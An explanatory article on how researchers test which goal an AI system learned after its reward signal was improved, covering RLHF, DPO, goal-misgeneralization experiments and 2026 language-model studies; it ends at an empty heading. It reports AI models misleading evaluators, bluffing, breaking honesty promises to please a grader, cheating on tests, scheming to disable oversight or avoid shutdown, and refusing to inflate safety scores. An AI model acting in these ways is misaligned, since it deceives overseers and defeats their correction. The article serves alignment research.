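# Testing what goals a system learned after improving its reward signal

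## Reward signals, learned goals and the tests that connect them

A reward signal is the score or preference judgement that training uses to reinforce some of an AI system's behaviours over others. Much of the research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, goes into improving these signals, for example by collecting better human judgements or closing a loophole that let a system score well with bad work. A paper that improves a reward signal has an objective-design result, meaning that training now rewards better behaviour than it did before.

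A system can often earn the same reward while pursuing different goals, so improving the reward signal does not by itself show which goal the system learned. The standard example is an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun but learned to run to the right through the levels. Some studies therefore change the reward signal and then test the trained system in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

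### How a reward signal shapes a language model

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews a version in which developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

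A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a language model itself, with an added layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The further one answer outscores the other, the more often people should pick it: equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over a dataset of comparisons, in which $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

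$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. (A gap of 2 costs 0.13 in the right direction and 2.13 in the wrong one.)

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, written $\pi$, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

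This objective favors a model that scores well but stays close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the known solution of the objective above, in which the best $\pi$ gives each answer its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that everything sums to one. Rearranging that solution gives the reward of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language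 model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, each relative to its starting likelihood, and puts most weight on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. This method matches RLHF only under an implicit assumption (*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, 2026), but both methods learn from the same comparisons. Where a program can check the work, for instance by running tests on code, developers can skip human comparisons and reward whatever passes.

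The loss in each of these formulas depends only on the probabilities the model gives to answers on the training prompts, not on its reasons for them. Two networks that give the same probabilities on those prompts therefore have the same loss, even if they would behave differently on other prompts. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that which one training produces then depends on the learning system's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

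### What a better signal is evidence of

Papers on reward design usually report one of three measures, each of which supports a different claim: accuracy on held-out comparisons, win rates, or benchmark scores of the trained model.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of testing accuracy on held-out comparisons. They built a reward model whose score breaks down into human-readable features, trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, and compared it with other reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They describe the result as "superior alignment performance", but the benchmark supports only the narrower claim that this reward model ranks answers well. Claims about language models trained on its scores need separate evidence.

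Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built *RewardBench 2*, checked how well its scores predict a reward model's results in use. On most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model selects one. The scores were much less predictive of results from reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained language models against 17 reward models, decent reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some top scorers did badly because they came from a different family of models than the one being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

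Other studies have also found only a loose link between reward-model benchmark scores and training results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to have worse RLHF results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with reinforcement-learning outcomes. In the *RM-Bench* (2024) experiments, however, reward models that favored substance over style were associated with language models that had less style bias. So a test of the reward signal can be informative about the trained model's tendencies, at least when it targets a specific one.

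A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people, or a model acting as judge, prefer the new model's answers to the old one's. It is evidence that the judges like the new answers better, but judges can prefer answers that do the intended task no better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 14.3% on programming problems and by 6.0% to 9.4% on question answering, while correctness barely changed. On programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

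Benchmark scores come closest to answering the question about goals, since they at least measure the trained model. Higher scores support the claim that the model behaves better on those tasks. But if two possible goals require the same behaviour on every benchmark task, a higher score is equally consistent with both.

### What counts as a learned goal

A learned goal, in the behavioural sense, is what the trained system's behaviour is directed at across situations, and it may differ from what the reward signal scored. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Under this definition, the system need not represent the goal internally or "desire" to reach it, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

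Some researchers doubt that a network has anything as unified as a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse heading for cheese, whose goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They see no general way to settle how finely to describe the goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers can measure only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats the question of which drives language models have, if any, as open and contested.

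An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), gives the doubt some support. A language model steered through a grid towards a goal square. When the grid also held a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This behaviour is consistent with either a single goal and a distraction or two goals of unequal strength.

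This is a good objection to any attempt to identify *the* goal of a network. It is weaker against the narrower question of which of two or three named goals better predicts the system's behaviour in situations that training did not cover. Researchers can answer that question without deciding whether the network "really" has goals, but their answer covers only the goals they named and the situations they tested.

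Those situations have to involve a distribution shift, i.e. a difference between the situations used in training and the ones in which the system is tested or used. A test also needs a distinguishing case, which is a situation where two goals that called for the same behaviour throughout training call for different behaviour. A shift from English questions in training to the same questions in French may not provide one, because an honest assistant and one that merely sounds honest may respond identically. The system also has to be competent in the distinguishing case, since a failure from lack of skill is no evidence about goals.

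### The paired design, applied to an honest assistant

A paired design has four steps:

1. Change the reward signal.
2. Train a matched comparison model, or matched baseline: same starting point, same amount of training, and the old signal.
3. List the rival goals that fit the training data.
4. Test both models on distinguishing cases.

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers questions about household appliances, and customers complain that it states guesses as facts. In step 1, the developers collect new comparisons in which raters prefer answers that admit doubt when the assistant does not know. But raters see only the text, not what the model knows, so the comparisons may reward answers that sound honest, even when they aren't. All the reward models tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured answers with a high stated confidence. The new comparisons could teach a reward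 model to favour modest wording instead.

For step 2, the developers train a second copy of the assistant on the old comparisons. Without this baseline, they could not tell whether a change came from the new signal or from more training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used such a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded truthfulness, fairness and similar traits, and compared it with a model that had the same start and computing budget but only standard data. The model trained on the changed data did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations. Because of the baseline, we can attribute the improvement to the changed 5%, but we cannot tell which goal produced it.

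A comparison of two reward signals can also match their expected value at the start of training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. "It follows" earned a guaranteed reward even without proof, so the model could bluff. "It does not follow" earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the supporting work. In the control runs, a lottery replaced the program and granted the larger reward at the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward was the same in both conditions at the start. When the honest answer's initial expected reward was 95% of the reward for bluffing, all four runs with the program ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. The conditions differed only in whether getting better at honest work increased the expected reward, which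 a comparison of average rewards before training would not reveal.

Step 3 is to consider what else the assistant could have learned from the new comparisons. At least three goals fit them: to report what its own information supports, to use language that sounds honest, and to say whatever the grader (the person or program that scores it) will mark highly. All three would lead the assistant to admit doubt on a question it cannot answer. The table adds three cases in which they lead to different responses.

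| Learned goal | Does not know the answer (as in training) | Knows the answer well | Shop tells it to call a product safe that it knows failed a test | Expects the grader to value a sale above honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report what its information supports | Admits doubt | Answers plainly | Does not call it safe | Stays honest |
| Sound honest | Admits doubt | Hedges anyway | Calls it safe, in a candid tone | Keeps the candid tone |
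| Score well with the grader | Admits doubt | Whatever it expects to score | Whatever it expects to score | Makes the sale |

Step 4 tests both assistants on these cases. The second column first requires checking that the assistant knows the answer, e.g. by asking the question many times in neutral wording. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a similar method to test honesty under pressure. It first elicits a model's belief, then compares it with what the model states when pressured to lie. Among the models of early 2025, highly capable ones tended to get over 70% of the facts right, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

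The situation in the last column is harder to set up, because a model may suspect a trap if it is simply told what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) avoids this by fine-tuning copies of a model on documents that describe what the grader rewards. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, so the results may not match the released model. In one coding task, the model had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when the documents said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. An assistant with a gap like the late checkpoint's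 would belong mostly in the bottom row of the table, even if it looked honest in training.

Comparing the two assistants matters as much as either one's result. If the new assistant answers plainly when it knows the answer, resists the shop's instruction and ignores the grader's supposed preferences, while the baseline does none of this, the new signal has plausibly changed the goal in the intended direction. If both assistants hedge everywhere, the signal has not changed the goal in that direction, even if raters now prefer the new assistant by a wide margin.

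Researchers test what goals a model has learned in several ways. Some give a trained model tasks unlike those it was trained on, or vary what it expects the grader to reward. Others ask auditors to find a model's hidden objective without telling them what it is. Still others look inside the network for patterns that represent a value or trait, which can help when two goals produce the same behaviour in every case tried so far.

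## Theory and simulated agents: when the reward is right and the goal is wrong

When a language model behaves badly after training, it is often hard to tell whether the reward signal was flawed or the model learned a wrong goal from a good signal. In simulated games, researchers can rule out a flawed signal because they choose the goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and reward exactly that.

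### How different goals earn the same score

Suppose an agent earns 1 point in each maze where it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but may not elsewhere. An agent that always goes to the corner has an expected score of 0.99, compared with 1.00 for an agent that always goes to the cheese. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so it could produce either agent.

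A random test does not reliably separate the two agents. A sample of 100 mazes contains no distinguishing case with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, in which case both agents score perfectly. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 300 mazes. Even then, testers would typically see only 3 failures, which look like ordinary mistakes unless somebody checks where the agent went.

When both agents are then tested in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner half the time, the cheese-seeking agent still scores 1.00, but the corner-seeking agent scores 0.50. The agents are the same as before, and their scores differ because their goals now conflict in half the mazes.

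### The first demonstrations

Researchers had discussed failures of this kind informally since at least 2016. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that played modified video games.

They first needed a definition that excludes agents that are merely incompetent. Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Either the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule $d$ without pursuing anything:

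$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight on each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal, $\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

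Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths through a small grid. For a path that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, the formula gave a 99.99% probability that the path came from an agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation becomes intractable in environments much larger than a grid, so for the games the researchers named a plausible proxy goal for each agent and compared the agent's behaviour with that goal.

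The definition also leaves open how low a "low" reward has to be. An agent can score below the maximum without causing any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing its performance instead with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, so they add a second reference value to separate such small accidents from catastrophes.

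The game experiments all used a correct reward and then changed the environment:

- **CoinRun.** In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.
- **Maze, with a fixed location.** The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In tests with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then retrained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. This helped, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.
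- **Maze, with two cues.** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102).
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own on-screen inventory.

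The maze with two cues is a slightly odd example of a "wrong" goal. Nothing in training favoured shape over colour, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. The maze is still the clearest illustration of the general point, because the agent had a strong preference even though the reward was consistent with both choices.

The claim that an agent ignored the coin also needs a control, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned nearly the same reward as it did with a visible coin, which suggests that it collected the visible coins by accident.

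#### Separating two proxies

The CoinRun agent did not pursue the coin, but at least two other goals, moving right and reaching the wall at the end of the level, fit its behavior both in training and in the levels with randomly placed coins. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. Every time the agent reached the wall (n=114), it went through and kept moving right.

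The training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, and neither matched the reward. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

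#### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and narrowed the definition by requiring that the system also be capable of achieving the *intended* goal in the new situation.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples came from an existing research project, and nobody had designed it to fail. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. A partner bot knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its own past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties.

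In another example, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Three versions trained with the same reward function but different episode lengths. One trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and got fewer apples as a result. The versions trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes switched to apples and behaved almost identically to each other.

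The short-episode agent ended up somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters". This complicates any test that matches a system to one goal from a list.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Minimax regret: two theorems

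The 2022 studies mostly diagnosed the problem, although both found that more varied training reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used a full paired design to compare training methods by the goals their agents learned. The reward function stayed the same, while the levels in which the agents were rewarded changed.

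Their theory generalizes the maze example above. Let $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) under the true goal $R$, when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true score. The share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

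The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average score on a fixed distribution. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then there exists a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies both of these:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\mathrm{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\mathrm{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

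$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\mathrm{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\mathrm{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

A policy can perform well enough in training to look successful and still lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. The corner-seeking agent fits this result with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $C$ just under 1.

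The second theorem replaces the average score with regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible score:

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the worst distribution of levels for it. *Every* policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\mathrm{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\mathrm{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

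In the proof, a policy that can see which level it is in can play each one optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The "within $\varepsilon$" condition in the second theorem is demanding. The corner-seeking agent is 0.01 short of the optimum on average, but its worst-case regret is 1, because the adversary can choose a distribution in which every maze has the cheese outside the corner. To satisfy the condition, training has to make regret low in *every* distribution of levels, which is much harder than achieving a good average. The theorem is therefore a reason to aim for low worst-case regret, but experiments are needed to find out whether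 a practical method achieves it.

The approach also assumes that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions hold for mazes. The second may not hold for the appliance shop's honest assistant, since its raters cannot see what it knows.

### Minimax regret: the experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods, all with the same kind of network and the same number of steps for updating it.

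The baseline was domain randomization, which draws new levels from the fixed training distribution throughout training. The second method, prioritised level replay, adds a simple adversary that stores 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. The third method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

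To estimate regret, the adversary needs the best possible score in a level. One version used the highest score the agent had achieved there. The other used the exact best score, calculated by a maze-solving algorithm, to simulate a better estimator than is available in practice.

The three environments are simplified versions of the 2022 environments. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that agents trained with domain randomization needed to learn the true goal.

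| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, where the cheese usually is | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

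The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal when the share was 1 in 100, while domain randomization failed. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, learned the true goal in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. The regret-based methods did better because, in most settings, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution.

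Low scores could also come from incompetence, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the failing agents had learned a different goal in two other ways. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal. Together, these results make incompetence an unlikely explanation.

More training was not a good substitute for the adversary. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization after 1.5 billion training steps was still less robust than most regret-based methods after 200 million.

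The regret-based methods had failures of their own, though:

- With realistic regret estimates, each method had a share of distinguishing levels below which it learned the proxy goal. An adversary cannot select levels that it never comes across. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, it worked even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution, but this requires edits that can create the right kind of level.
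- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimator did *worse* than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels there, so the agent rarely achieves a high score by chance. The best score so far is then a poor guide to the best possible one, and the adversary selects the wrong levels.
- Some agents had blind spots. The researchers moved the cheese around one maze layout, and found particular positions where an otherwise robust agent failed.

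They also tried an adversary that looked for levels with low scores rather than high regret. It filled around 80% of its store with mazes where the cheese was unreachable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Looking for high regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in an impossible maze, so the regret there is zero.

This is good evidence that a change in training can change the learned goal in the intended direction, because the true goal, the proxy and the baseline are all known. It is weaker evidence about systems where nobody can list the proxies. Researchers can use the training method without knowing the proxy goal, but they did need to know it to build the test.

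### What behaviour cannot settle

Trying to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, without a list of candidate goals, resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what an agent does. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in that field in 2016.

Some reward functions differ but favour the same behaviour everywhere. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision, and neither does adding a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt (the term that cancelled in the derivation of DPO). No experiment can tell such functions apart, but for most purposes nobody needs to. Other reward functions favour the same behaviour only in the situations that the observer has seen. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are an example, and a new maze with the cheese away from the corner can tell them apart.

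More data of the same type may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. They work out which ambiguities remain after learning from different sources, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and how these affect later uses such as training a policy. Someone designing a test then needs to know whether the remaining reward functions would ever lead to meaningfully different actions.

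The problem gets worse if the agent might be irrational. Suppose a mouse walks past the cheese and goes to the corner. It may want the corner and plan well, want the cheese and plan badly, or hate the corner and reliably do the opposite of what it wants. An agent that perfectly maximises $R$ acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises $-R$, so no observation of behaviour in any maze can tell them apart.

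*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that picking the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Part of the difficulty is that an agent pursuing a goal behaves exactly like an agent that has the opposite goal and always acts against it. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is barely any longer. To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer also has to assume something about how competently the agent pursues its goals.

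The maze experiments assume that an agent that can find its way to a corner can also find its way to cheese, and that it uses this ability to pursue whatever goal it has. These assumptions seem reasonable for a small network in a maze, but they need more support for a language model that may have reasons to hide what it can do.

### Which goal does training select?

If several goals fit the training data, it would help to know which ones training tends to produce. AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict this with their behavioural selection model, which treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, the parts of an AI model's computation that drive its actions. A pattern is more likely to be present in deployment if the actions it drives cause training to keep it.

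Suppose training rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the easiest way to pass is to write the expected outputs directly into the program. Three different motivations can lead the model to do this. A reward-seeker does it because it wants the reward itself, or something very close to it. A schemer has a different long-term goal, and scores well so that training will keep it and it can pursue that goal later. A third kind of model has several proxy goals, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, which it learned because pursuing them tended to score well.

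In deployment, these motivations would lead to different behavior. The schemer might try to disable oversight given the opportunity. The reward-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score, including ways that nobody saw in training. The bundle of proxies would probably keep up its bad coding habits, but would be unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it had never needed before. Observing that a model cheats on tests is therefore not enough to determine which motivation it has, so some researchers now measure reward-seeking in language models directly.

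Shah and colleagues describe a similar pair of models. One does the task as its designers intended, while the other pursues an undesired goal but knows that bad behaviour could get it shut down. The two behave identically in training, even with a perfect reward.

The selection model is a simplification that leaves out what happens when an AI model reflects on its own goals, which could matter more than selection. It also explains little about goals that change during deployment, for instance as models with long memories communicate with each other.

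Some people go a step further and argue that scheming is likely because so many different long-term goals would lead to it, whereas only a few goals are the ones that designers intended. The objection to this is that a count of possible goals says nothing about probability without the network's prior, i.e. how readily this network and training method produce each goal to begin with. For two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

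$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid g_1)}{P(D \mid g_2)} \cdot \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

If both goals fit the training data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and only the priors determine which goal is more likely. Suppose a thousand scheming goals each have a prior of one in a million, and the intended goal has a prior of one in a hundred. The intended goal is then ten times as likely as all the scheming goals combined. Other priors can reverse this, so the objection gives us reason to distrust the counting argument but doesn't show that we should expect the intended goal.

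Experiments in Cheese on a Dish give direct evidence that the network's prior matters. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one thing. For their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one, to bias the agent towards the dish. When they marked the dish just once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. With more copies, domain randomization became much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents. The reward and the two goals were the same in every case, so a prediction based on counting goals would have been the same each time.

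Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or is achieved more often, as collecting keys is compared with opening chests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. The researchers put trained agents in new environments with two objects and record how often the agents go for each, which gives a distribution of preferences rather than a single goal. Training history is likely to matter even more for language models, which go through several stages of training and can end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

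## Language models tested on tasks unlike their training

Researchers can create a distribution shift in a maze experiment by moving the cheese, but language models train on so much text that it is rarely clear which tasks are new to them. In several studies from 2026, researchers therefore changed one known part of a model's training and then tested the model on tasks that differed from that part. The tasks can differ in subject, in format (for example, using software tools instead of answering a question) or in the kind of behaviour they require.

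### A change to 5% of the training data

In the broadest of these studies, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded good character. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve subject areas, from medicine to creative writing. A language model then wrote conversations to fit a given trait and subject, along with criteria for grading the answers. In one conversation, a user who is writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer clearly retracts the claim and doesn't invent another citation.

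On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the matched baseline 0.406. The more informative result is its average gain of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 outside evaluations. After a correction for running so many comparisons, 30 of the gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on 3 evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained three more models, each with a different version of the changed 5%:

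| Conversations in the changed 5% | What the reward favoured | Result against the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve subjects | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
| Everything except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, 14 of them significantly |
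| All twelve subjects | Generic helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 representative evaluations |

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of transfer. Its largest reported gain was on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The changed data consisted of conversations about medicine, which contain no programming tests, so the model can't have learned a specific rule about such tests from them. The gain on a general misalignment score, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

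The generic-helpfulness run matters most for working out what caused the gains. The trait run differed from the baseline in both its conversations and its reward. The conversations are hard cases full of pressure and conflicting interests, and practice on them might make a model more careful whatever the reward. So the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. This is good evidence that the gains came from the reward. If a study adds new data and compares the result only with the old model, its results can't separate these two explanations.

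It is less clear what the model learned from the reward. On the alignment evaluations, the trait model refused in 23.9% of cases and the baseline in 13.2%, and a model can do well on many safety tests just by refusing. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on prompts that both answered. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

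The average gain is about 0.20 on the seven of the 20 evaluations that are the researchers' own trait tests, but about 0.06 on the other 13. Almost no gain remains on two of the tests most relevant to hidden goals, with 0.002 on a test for scheming and −0.003 on one for deceptive reasoning. This comparison may understate the trait model's gains, since it excludes cases where that model refused to do something bad and the baseline went ahead. But it suggests that some of the improvement on those tests comes from the model being more ready to refuse.

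Some of the gains may also come from greater competence. The trait model did better on graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and on a software engineering benchmark (30.5% against 23.4%). The researchers present these results as a sign that the training did no damage. But if the model knows more or reasons better, that could partly explain its better medical answers without any change in its goals.

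#### Resistance to later changes

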